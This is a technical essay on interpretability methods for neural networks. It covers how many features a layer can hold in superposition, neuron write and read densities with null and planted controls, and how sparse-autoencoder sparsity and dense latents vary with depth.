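The conclusion about training doesn't hold up when the same method is applied to random vectors. Their cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so Guha's rule gives ε = 2/√d. Then dε² = 4, and the random-vector formula gives room for about four directions at any width, even for a set of 32,000 random vectors. This happens because Guha fitted the formula to the largest cosine in each set, while the rule for ε gives a value that some pairs exceed. Llama 2 7B's ε is about twice the random value of 0.031, so by this measure its token vectors overlap more than random ones.

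The same control also affects Guha's finding that wider models have smaller ε. Guha suggests, among other explanations, that these models may give up capacity for more reliable reading, but 2/√d also falls with width.

The estimate of 40 million also depends heavily on which version of the formula is used. The one-parameter version above gives 2.2 billion for the same model, although Guha fitted both versions to the same data. At d = 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and that they describe how many features could fit, not how many a model uses.

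### From token vectors to middle layers

Guha's estimate applies to a middle layer only if the features there tolerate the same overlap as the input tokens, which Guha presents as an untested hypothesis. There are reasons to doubt it. In untied models, a token's input and output vectors are mostly close to perpendicular, and the two matrices have different distributions of cosines, so the tolerance we estimate depends on which matrix we measure. Input embeddings also differ between models. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that in almost all the models it examined, most cosines between input embeddings are above zero, sometimes by a wide margin.

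*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports the average cosine between the activation vectors of different prompts at each layer. It is about 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, and it changes little with depth. These cosines don't measure the angles between feature directions. If every activation contains the same large component, the cosines will be high even if all the feature directions are perpendicular.

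*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It covers 40 published matrices of directions, 24 from SAE decoders and 16 from the output weights of MLPs, with between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. For each matrix, they computed the average squared interference under its best linear readout and divided it by the floor (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), where n is the number of directions and d the number of dimensions. Random matrices of the same shapes gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 published matrices gave higher ratios, from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

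Borobia and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised copy of a model. In all ten layers they compared, the ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065, so most of the excess probably comes from what the trained model learned and not from fitting an SAE. The excess varied with depth but not with the number of latents. The worst-case limit, the number of active features at which some feature has no reliable linear readout, was also 4 to 40 lower for the trained directions than for random directions.

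Middle layers therefore don't seem to pack their directions more efficiently than chance, at least as far as SAE latents represent the real features. So Guha's optimised packing is a doubtful model of these layers. Vompa's random directions are a better starting point, though probably slightly optimistic.

### Applying a limit at one depth

Since d is the same at every layer, the storage and reading limits change with depth only if the number of active features, the tolerated error or the pattern of features that occur together changes. Vompa's formula shows how sensitive the answer is. Solved for n, it becomes

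n ≤ (δ/2) · exp(dε²/(2k))

With d = 4,096, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula guarantees room for about 660 million random directions at k = 20, but only about 1,800 at k = 40. The second figure is lower than the 4,096 features that would fit at right angles because the formula gives a guaranteed number of random directions, not the maximum number of features. So a twofold error in k can change the estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand. Researchers usually estimate k from the L0 of an SAE, which depends partly on the sparsity they chose in training.

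A proven maximum is useful mainly for rejecting counts that are too high. If someone counts more features in a layer than linear probes could read at the measured k, then either some of those features are not real or later layers do not read all of them linearly. The maximum does not show how crowded a layer is, because a layer with room for 40 million directions may use all of them or only 4,000.

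## Counting the units that write to and read from a direction

A model's weights give some evidence about which directions it uses, because a direction is useful only if earlier units write to it and later units read from it. Write density and read density measure how many units do each. Both are easy to misinterpret, because the raw counts change steadily with depth even in a network with random weights.

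### The procedure

GPT-2 small is a convenient example. It has d = 768 and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, with 3,072 neurons each. Its neurons are not gated, so each has one input vector and one output vector.

1. Choose a direction r and scale it to length 1. It can be a neuron's own vector or a column of an SAE's decoder.
2. Take the output vector of every neuron in earlier layers and the input vector of every neuron in later layers, and scale them to length 1 as well.
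3. Compute the cosine of each of these vectors with r.
4. Set a threshold t and count the cosines whose absolute value exceeds it, separately for the earlier and the later neurons.
5. Divide each count by the number of candidates.

The two results are the write density and the read density of r. When r comes from a neuron, the write count should use the neuron's input vector, to find the units that feed it, and the read count should use its output vector, to find the units that can read its output. The two counts then describe different directions unless the neuron's input and output vectors align. Gerstner and Schütze found that this alignment depends on depth.

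Before each MLP, GPT-2 normalises the token's vector by subtracting the mean of its 768 coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor and adding a constant. A neuron's stored input vector is therefore not quite the direction it reads from the unnormalised residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, corrects for this by multiplying each coordinate of the input vector by its learned factor and then subtracting the vector's mean. The division scales every coordinate equally, so it doesn't affect cosines, and the constant only changes the neuron's bias.

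Counting all neuron pairs takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 3,072² neuron pairs, so there are about 623 million cosines to compute. Wang's program computes these and the attention heads' connections in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

The earlier neurons can nearly always jointly produce r, so testing whether they can, though simpler, would tell us little. Any 768 linearly independent output vectors span the whole stream, and a single layer has 3,072 output vectors. Even 400 random vectors cover on average 400/768, or 52%, of the squared length of any direction. The 2026 paper *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* shows that high coverage can be misleading. It measured how much of an Arabic dialect's direction lies in the space spanned by the output vectors of neurons selected for that dialect. For the Rabat dialect in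 one model, the coverage was high, but random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer covered nearly as much.

### Chance matches and depth

At d = 768, the cosine between a random vector and r has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036. About 0.27% of random vectors exceed a threshold of three standard deviations (0.108) in absolute value, so a layer of 3,072 neurons would have about 8 matches by chance.

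| Layer of the neuron | Earlier neurons | Writers expected by chance | Later neurons | Readers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33,792 | 91 |
| 3 | 9,216 | 25 | 24,576 | 66 |
| 6 | 18,432 | 50 | 15,360 | 41 |
| 9 | 27,648 | 75 | 6,144 | 17 |
| 11 | 33,792 | 91 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in this table comes from random vectors. Without the table, a reader could plausibly take the raw counts as evidence that early neurons broadcast to the whole network and late neurons combine information from many sources.

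Dividing by the number of candidates removes the trend, since the density expected by chance is 0.27% at every depth. Suppose a neuron in layer 9 has 80 matching writers and a neuron in layer 3 has 40. The layer 9 neuron's density is 0.29%, barely above chance, while the layer 3 neuron's is 0.43%, about 1.6 times chance.

Densities still aren't equally reliable at every depth. A count expected to be 8 by chance typically varies by about 3, and one expected to be 91 varies by about 10. In a random network, most write densities fall between 0.08% and 0.46% in layer 1 and between 0.21% and 0.33% in layer 11. The neurons with the highest write density would therefore be mostly from early layers, and those with the highest read density would be mostly from late layers. A fairer score subtracts the expected count from the observed count and divides by the count's standard deviation. The layer 9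 neuron described above scores 0.6, and the layer 3 neuron scores 3.0. With more than 30,000 neurons to score, dozens would reach 3 by chance, so a single score of 3.0 is weak evidence too.

The threshold also has to change with the width of the model. A cosine threshold of 0.108 lets through 8 random neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, but at d = 4,096 it is about seven standard deviations and would let through practically none.

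### Planted writers

In addition to a null control, which shows how many matches to expect by chance, a planted control shows how much real structure the count would miss. The planted control adds a known amount of r to the output vectors of some randomly chosen earlier neurons, rescales the vectors to length 1, and checks how many pass the threshold.

A neuron that writes equally along m perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√m with each. We would therefore expect a planted component of 0.2 from a neuron that writes along 25 such directions, and 0.05 from one that writes along 400. The table gives the share of planted writers that the count detects at d = 768, calculated with the normal approximation.

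| Planted component | Equal directions per neuron | Found at t = 0.108 | Found at t = 0.15 | Found at t = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 5% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 40% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 44 | 87% | 48% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 25 | 99% | 90% | 46% |
| 0.30 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| None (chance matches per layer) | – | 8 | 0.09 | 0.00007 |

A higher threshold can be better than the lowest one, even though the lowest finds the most writers. If we plant 20 writers with a component of 0.2 for a neuron in layer 9, the count at a threshold of 0.108 rises from about 75 to 95, which is only a little over two standard deviations. At 0.15, the method finds 18 of the 20, and the expected number of chance matches is less than one.

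The lower threshold is better for detecting many weak writers. If 500 earlier neurons each have a component of 0.05 along the direction, the count at 0.108 rises by about 25, or three standard deviations, while the count at 0.15 hardly changes. Summing the squared cosines detects them more clearly. For a neuron in layer 9, the sum expected by chance is 27,648/768 = 36, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the weak writers add 1.25, or four standard deviations. A low count at a high threshold therefore rules out a group of specialised writers, but a feature could still come from hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little.

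### Nulls for real weights

All the chance figures so far assume that the vectors of unrelated neurons point in random directions, but in a trained model these neurons can still have something in common.

They may share a large coordinate. Trained transformers often have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest; in GPT-2, coordinates 447 and 138 have the largest activations. Suppose r and every output vector have a value of 0.2 in the same coordinate. That adds 0.04 to every cosine, which raises the share above 0.108 from 0.27% to 2.4%. A layer then contributes about 75 matches, where random vectors would give 8.

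Unequal variance has a similar effect. If the vectors vary mostly within a smaller subspace, their cosines spread out as though d were smaller. With 400 effective dimensions, their standard deviation is 0.05 instead of 0.036, and about 95 neurons per layer pass by chance.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* when they compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 is at least six standard deviations below the mean for random vectors. When they instead drew each vector independently from that layer's real outputs, a typical strongly negative cosine was only about three standard deviations below the mean. The effect appears real under both nulls, but it looks much larger against random vectors.

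Cancellation between layers matters when interpreting write counts. In five of the seven model families examined, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the one before had added. A neuron with a cosine of −0.3 with r may therefore be erasing a feature rather than writing it. For ordinary neurons like GPT-2's, whose activations are mostly positive, it makes sense to report positive and negative matches separately. The sign is less informative for gated neurons.

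There are several ways to build a stricter null, and each one preserves a different part of the real weights.

| Null | Construction | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Multiply all output vectors in a layer by one random rotation matrix | Their lengths and the angles between them |
| Coordinate shuffle | Within each coordinate, permute the values among the layer's neurons | The size and outliers of each coordinate |
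| Matched covariance | Draw vectors from a normal distribution with the layer's real mean and covariance | Shared coordinates and unequal variance |
| Other neurons' directions | Replace r with the input vectors of other neurons in its layer | The real writers, and whatever the layer's input vectors have in common |

Randomly rotating the output vectors gives the same expected count as replacing them with independent random vectors, but it changes how much the count varies. If 50 output vectors are nearly identical, they all pass the threshold together or all fail, so the count varies far more than it would for 50 independent vectors. The rotation must apply to either the output vectors or r, but not both, because rotating them together preserves every cosine and reproduces the observed count.

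*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) used a related null on small gated networks. It randomised the orientations of the gate and value weights 5,000 times while keeping their lengths fixed, and no randomised network had as many specialised neurons as the trained one. This shows that the weights are not oriented at random, which is easy for a trained network to satisfy. Shared coordinates could also make a network differ from a rotation null, so the test can't distinguish them from neurons that write the same feature.

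Shuffling and matching the covariance both address shared coordinates directly. The choice of random directions can make a large difference, as Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found with activations in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Earlier work reported that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions far more than random changes of the same size did. Lee and Heimersheim replaced the uniformly random directions with differences between random vectors that had the real mean and covariance. This mostly closed the gap at layer 6, though the match varied by layer.

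The matched covariance null can also be too strict. If 300 neurons in a layer really do write one feature, the fitted covariance will have high variance along that feature's direction. The simulated neurons will then write along it more often too, which raises the null count and hides some of the real effect. A count that exceeds the rotation null but not the matched covariance null could therefore reflect either a shared coordinate or a feature that many neurons write, and the only way to tell is to look at the direction itself.

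A looser match between the random matrices and the trained weights is sometimes enough. The 2024 paper *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* looked for heads whose weights implement a known relation between tokens. As a null, it drew random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as the real matrices in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed the test, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the five other models. The exact choice of null probably matters little with a test this demanding, but it matters a lot at a threshold of three standard deviations.

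### Counts in trained language models

Nobody appears to have published write and read densities for every neuron, layer by layer, in a language model. Wang's census of GPT-2 small comes closest, comparing all 623 million neuron pairs with the exact distribution for random directions.

| Threshold | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed | Observed writers per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 | 15 |
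| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 | 4.2 |
| 0.30 | fewer than 1 | 26,100 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | fewer than 1 | 2,066 | 0.06 |

The last column is the number of observed pairs divided by the 33,792 neurons in layers 1 to 11, since no neurons come before layer 0. The average number of readers per neuron in layers 0 to 10 is the same, because each pair has one writer and one reader.

These averages don't show how the counts vary with depth. If the 511,605 pairs were spread evenly over the 66 layer pairs, the average write count at 0.15 would rise from 2.5 in layer 1 to 28 in layer 11. So real connections can produce the same trend as chance matches, even if every pair of layers is equally connected.

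The ratio to chance is not a good summary either, because it rises from 28 at a threshold of 0.15 to about 10,000 at 0.20. The excess over chance is easier to interpret. About 0.08% of pairs exceed 0.15, compared with 0.003% for random directions, so alignment this strong is much more common than expected by chance, but still rare.

Shared coordinates seem to cause little trouble in this model once the input vectors include the normalisation. Wang estimated the spread of the cosines separately for each distance between layers, and it matched the random value to within 3%. At a threshold as low as 0.108, though, even a 3% wider spread would raise the share of chance matches by a third, from 0.27% to 0.36%. At 0.20 it would raise the expected number of pairs from 14 to about 35, which is negligible next to 140,927.

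A spread estimated from the data can be too large, because the data include the real connections. For attention heads, Wang found that using the ordinary standard deviation could inflate the estimate up to fivefold and eliminate 61% of the connections between heads. Estimates based on the median avoid this.

Some of the aligned neurons fire together. Wang calls pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 "wires". On ordinary text, the activations of the two neurons in a wire had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Among three models with the same shape and the same number of candidate pairs, GPT-2 small has 2,066 wires, Pythia-160m has 725 and GPT-Neo-125M has 376. So a high count in one model may reflect how its developers trained it more than what language models need.

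Measures that average over whole subspaces usually come out near chance. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared the 64 directions in which each layer's output is most sensitive with the 64 input directions to which the next layer responds most. In three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the overlap was at or near the random value. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) likewise found that the attention heads of a small model read from and write to subspaces that overlap about as much as random ones. These results are compatible with Wang's. If fewer than one pair in a thousand is aligned, the aligned pairs will barely change an average over many directions. Wang's layer-by-layer map also shows most neuron-to-neuron blocks at about chance level.

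That map does show a clear trend with depth for the token embedding matrix, which also writes to the residual stream. For each neuron, Wang tested whether its input vector lies along directions where the token vectors are unusually large. The share of neurons above chance, minus the share below it, was 8% in layer 0 and 88% in layer 11. However, the baseline is again random rotation, which Wang warns overstates significance when the vectors are unevenly distributed, as token vectors are.

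The only published count of read density by layer covers just a few directions. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) counted the neurons in a 32-layer model whose gate vectors had an unusually large projection onto a direction associated with calm. The share expected by chance was 0.27%. In the later layers, the measured share was between 1.0 and 2.7 times that, including 61 of 9,216 neurons in layer 24 and 54 in layer 31.

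### Features per neuron

Write and read counts start from a direction. It is also possible to start from a neuron and ask how many features it serves.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each channel, the counterpart of a neuron in such networks, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They turned the patches into vectors using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how much better each cluster fits its best text description than the next best. Each score is first compared with its own null and converted to a value between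 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning chance, so a channel at chance has an index of about 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar report that the index distinguishes real channels from null ones with a score of 0.987 in layer4, the network's last stage, and 0.940 in layer3, the stage before it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Index values were also higher in layer4, where the median was above layer3's 75th percentile.

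The null for cluster separation doesn't work as described. It rotates all of a channel's patch vectors together, which preserves the distances between them and therefore the separation of the clusters. Comparing against this null should put every channel near 0.5. Yet the separation score alone supposedly distinguishes real channels from null ones perfectly in layer4, so the actual code may have done something else. The null for class labels is sound because it shuffles the cluster assignments, and the class-label score alone reaches 0.934 in layer4 and 0.890 in layer3.

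I would be cautious about reading the difference between the stages as growing polysemanticity. Channels in the last stage tend to respond to objects and their parts, while those in the stage before tend to respond to textures and simple patterns. Clusters of object patches should match class labels more closely than clusters of texture patches, even if channels in both stages respond to the same number of things. The text-description score is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar switched to a different text encoder, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old ones. Even a reliable trend wouldn't show that superposition is denser in the later stage, because polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition.

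Counting features per neuron is easier when the features are known. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) divided 16 true-or-false inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs in any pair were true. The pairs, or clauses, are the known features, and the signs of the weights show which neurons serve each clause.

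Adler and colleagues call the group of neurons used for a clause its code. The clause "x₃ and x₁₁" used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, all of which had positive weights for both inputs, a negative bias and a positive weight to the output. One true input usually did not overcome the bias, but two did. The clause "x₉ and x₁₃" used neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and "x₅ and x₁₂" used 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Neuron 4 was used for four clauses. The inputs x₃ and x₄ formed no clause, but when both were true, they together activated neurons 0 and 4. That was only two neurons, compared with six for "x₃ and x₁₁", and another neuron with a negative weight to the output offset the false signal.

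Sign patterns also need to be compared with chance. If each weight were positive or negative at random, about 4 of the 16 neurons would have positive weights for any given pair of inputs, and about 2 of those would also have a positive output weight. Codes of four to six neurons are larger than that, but not by a wide margin in so small a network. Adler and colleagues provided stronger evidence by recovering the clauses from the weights. They took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This nearly always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to learn the task well.

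The network had twice as many neurons as clauses, so it could have given each clause its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produced shared codes because they far outnumber one-to-one arrangements, though they have not proved this. Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons appeared here even though superposition was unnecessary.

They also varied the load directly, using clauses of four inputs and networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Training error began to appear when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

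## How often features fire at each depth

To measure how often features fire, researchers need activations on real text and a way to split each activation vector into features. A model's weights show which units could use a direction, but not how often text activates it. Most researchers estimate k, the number of features active on a token. If a layer has n features, their average firing rate is k/n.

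### An early estimate for BERT

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, estimated k at every layer of four small versions of BERT, a language model from Google. They used sparse coding, a relative of the SAE that has no encoder. It searches for a dictionary Φ of unit-length directions and, for each activation vector x, a list α of non-negative coefficients that minimise

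‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets the trade-off between them.

Deng and colleagues compared four ways to estimate k from the result. Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated k. The minimised quantity itself changes with the scale of the activations, so it can't be compared between layers. The other two metrics correct for scale. The average coefficient norm divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. Coefficients of 4, 4 and 4 give 3, while 4, 1 and 1 give 1.5, so weakly active features count for less. The normalised loss divides the minimised quantity by λ times the largest coefficient. It equals the average coefficient norm when the reconstruction is perfect and is higher otherwise.

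As a control, Deng and colleagues generated activations from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions, with a known average number of active features and added noise. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 1, so the correct reading was half the number of active features. Both scale-corrected metrics tracked it up to about 20 and then levelled off. They still worked when the noise was halved or doubled, when the dictionary was twice as large, and when the number of true features was doubled to 2,048. With only 64 dimensions, however, the metrics did not reliably distinguish data with 20 active features from data with no sparse structure.

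The null controls were three datasets without sparse structure: Gaussian noise, Gaussian vectors rescaled to have very different lengths, and vectors whose coordinates were all +1 or −1. Both scale-corrected metrics separated these datasets from the sparse data. The count of nonzero coefficients failed on the rescaled vectors, and the raw loss failed on the Gaussian noise.

The normalised loss on the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the small TinyStories models was far below its value for Gaussian noise. It rose with the width of the model, but more slowly than the width. To compare layers, Deng and colleagues ran the four BERT models on Wikipedia abstracts and used dictionaries of 16d directions, which explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer. The embedding layer was the sparsest. The estimated number of active features generally rose over the following layers and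 fell in the last ones.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the model detects more features with depth and finally keeps only those useful for predicting the next token. But BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so this explanation doesn't quite fit the models they measured. The largest of the four has only eight layers. Because of limited computing power, they also used the same λ at every layer of a model. In their tests, λ worked best at about a tenth of the largest coefficient. If the activations grow with depth, a fixed λ becomes relatively weaker in later layers, which could alter the profile.

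### L0 is partly a training choice

Researchers have since trained SAEs on every layer of much larger models. Plotting the L0 of these SAEs against depth would mostly show how the researchers configured the training, so it would not be a reliable update of the BERT result.

The simplest case is the top-k SAE, which keeps the k largest latents on each token. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained top-k SAEs on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then converted each one to use a fixed threshold that keeps the same number of latents on average. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) sets L0 to 50 or 100 at every layer of seven models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a measured L0 between 63.3 and 64.0 at two layers in each of several models. Yet the share of latents that separately trained SAEs had in common ranged from about 6% to 74%, so SAEs with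 the same L0 can have very different dictionaries.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents, after scaling the activations to an average squared length of 1. Activating one more latent therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. With λ = 0.0006, or 0.06% of the average squared length, SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B activated about 50 latents per token. L0 is an outcome of training here, but it still depends on the choice of λ. Lieberum and colleagues trained and released several SAEs per layer with different values of λ.

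A trained dictionary need not have one natural L0. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a training loss that rewards a single SAE for reconstructing well at every number of active latents up to a maximum.

The average firing rate of the latents is L0 divided by the dictionary width. With an L0 of 50, it is 0.31% for 16,384 latents and 0.0095% for 524,288. In Lieberum and colleagues' histograms, most latents fired less often in wider dictionaries, but a cluster of latents that fire extremely often remained. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports such latents across many SAEs. Typically only 0.02 to 0.04% of a dictionary fired on more than 90% of inputs, but in one SAE for a Pythia model the share was 10.18%. That SAE is hardly sparse, since at least 9% of its latents must be active on an average input.

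### Layers compared at a fixed width or error

A fair comparison between layers would fix the dictionary width and the reconstruction error, then find the L0 each layer needs to reach that error. Lieberum and colleagues plot error against L0 for a range of layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and describe the curves as varying smoothly with depth, but don't give a single L0 for each layer.

Other studies fix only some of these quantities. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the Gemma Scope SAE whose L0 is closest to 100 at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with a target L0 of 80 or 160, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. *DLM-Scope* (2026)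 covers two diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

| Study | Model | Held fixed | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Four BERT models | Width of 16d, at least 98% of variance explained | Fewest active features at the embedding, more in the middle, fewer again at the end |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Gemma-2-2B | L0 near 100 | Unexplained variance from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22 |
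| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Width and L0 | Little damage to predictions in the first two layers, most in layers 2 to 4, then gradually less |
| *DLM-Scope* | Two diffusion models | Reconstruction error | Deeper layers typically need a larger L0 |

A transformer trained on medical records instead of text shows a similar pattern across depth to BERT. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) used SAEs with 3,072 latents, 16 of them active, at each depth. The variance they explained was nearly total at the input, fell to its lowest at layer 6, and partly recovered towards the output.

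All of these studies are consistent with the earliest layers being the easiest to describe with few latents. This is plausible because the residual stream there consists mostly of the token's own embedding. The results differ on whether the hardest layers are near the start, in the middle or near the end.

Some of the disagreement comes from the error measures. In the 28-layer Qwen model, an error introduced after layer 3 passes through 24 more layers, while an error after the last layer passes through none. The damage to predictions could therefore shrink with depth even if the number of active features stayed the same. He, Wang and colleagues found that the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance throughout the network, and that doubling the L0 barely changed that share, although it did reduce the damage to predictions. When explained variance responds so weakly to L0, a small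 change in the error target can change the required L0 by a factor of two, so comparing layers at a fixed error doesn't resolve the disagreement either.

Explained variance also has more than one definition. Lieberum and colleagues compare the squared error with the error from always predicting the mean activation, while *Llama Scope* compares it with the squared length of the activation. If a constant component accounts for 80% of the average squared length, an SAE that outputs only this constant scores 0 on the first definition and 80% on the second. Large constant components are realistic, since activations from different prompts have an average cosine of 0.8 in a Pythia model.

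The text also affects these measurements. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a document and then rises quickly. The 53% figure for Gemma-2-2B comes from prompts for specific tasks, so it may not hold for ordinary documents. Overall, there is decent evidence that k is low at the input and weaker evidence that it rises afterwards. For models that predict the next token, it remains uncertain whether k falls at the end as it does in BERT. Measurements on networks with random weights would also be needed to separate the effect of training from the effects of the architecture and the text.

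### One dictionary for every layer

SAEs trained separately on each layer can't easily show whether a feature that fires at layer 5 is still active at layer 15, because each has its own dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE per model on the residual stream vectors from all layers, treating each vector as a separate example. Most of the models they studied were from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, and 32 latents were active on each vector.

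Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. To test this, they treated each latent's activations as a distribution over layers and calculated the variance. A latent that is active at only one layer has a variance of zero.

Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single latent fired was on average between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents appear at many depths. On a single token, however, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its overall variance. If activity were spread evenly over a 12-layer model, the total variance would be 11.9. Ratios of 70% and 5% would then leave a variance of 0.42 on a single token, a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a layer. A typical latent thus fires in a narrow range of layers, and that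 range differs from token to token.

One possible explanation is that the same feature changes direction as it moves through the network. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a set of learned transformations that map each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. With the tuned lens, activity on a single token spread over more layers, but the ratio across all tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, and the overall pattern stayed similar.

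They also checked whether the dictionary contained a separate copy of each latent for every layer. They used independent random vectors as a null control. For a planted control, they copied a smaller set of random vectors once per layer and added noise as large as the vectors. Two noisy copies of the same vector share half their variance, so their cosine similarity is about 0.5, and the planted data had a clear second peak there. The trained dictionaries had slightly more similar pairs than the null control but far fewer than the planted one. This rules out a large number of near-copies, but not copies whose directions differ much more.

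The brevity may be partly an artefact of the method. Lawson and colleagues standardised the residual stream vectors before encoding them, and the norm of these vectors grows with depth. A component that no later layer touches therefore becomes a smaller share of the vector and can drop out of the top 32, even though later layers can still read it. The SAE also loses a good deal of information, since replacing activations with its reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B. Because 32 latents are active at every layer by design, this kind of multi-layer SAE can't show how k changes with depth.

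### Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens

Dense latents fit poorly with the idea that features are rare. Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents reflect something in the model or a failure of SAE training. At layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, they set the activations to zero within the subspace that the dense latents span and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

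This is good evidence that the dense activity originates in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that each dense latent is a separate feature. The dense subspace probably contains more of the variance than the control subspace, so removing directions with equal variance would have been a stricter control. Sun and colleagues provide stronger support by identifying the functions of some dense latents, which they sorted into six kinds.

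| Kind | What its activity follows | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; text position throughout |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Mainly early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
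| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | One opposed pair, consistently |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Dense only at the last layer |

Context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the usual picture of a feature, because their directions seem to track whichever topic is active instead of having a fixed meaning. An opposed pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the second model found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from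 the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that the directions have a very abstract fixed meaning.

Some nullspace latents affect how certain the model is. Removing the direction of one of them changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, far more than removing random latents did. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held the final normalisation's scaling factor constant, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through the normalisation.

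The 21 alphabet latents made up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, so the layer had about 105 dense latents. These are 0.6% of the dictionary's 16,384 latents, but each fires on at least 10% of tokens, so more than 10 of them are active on an average token.

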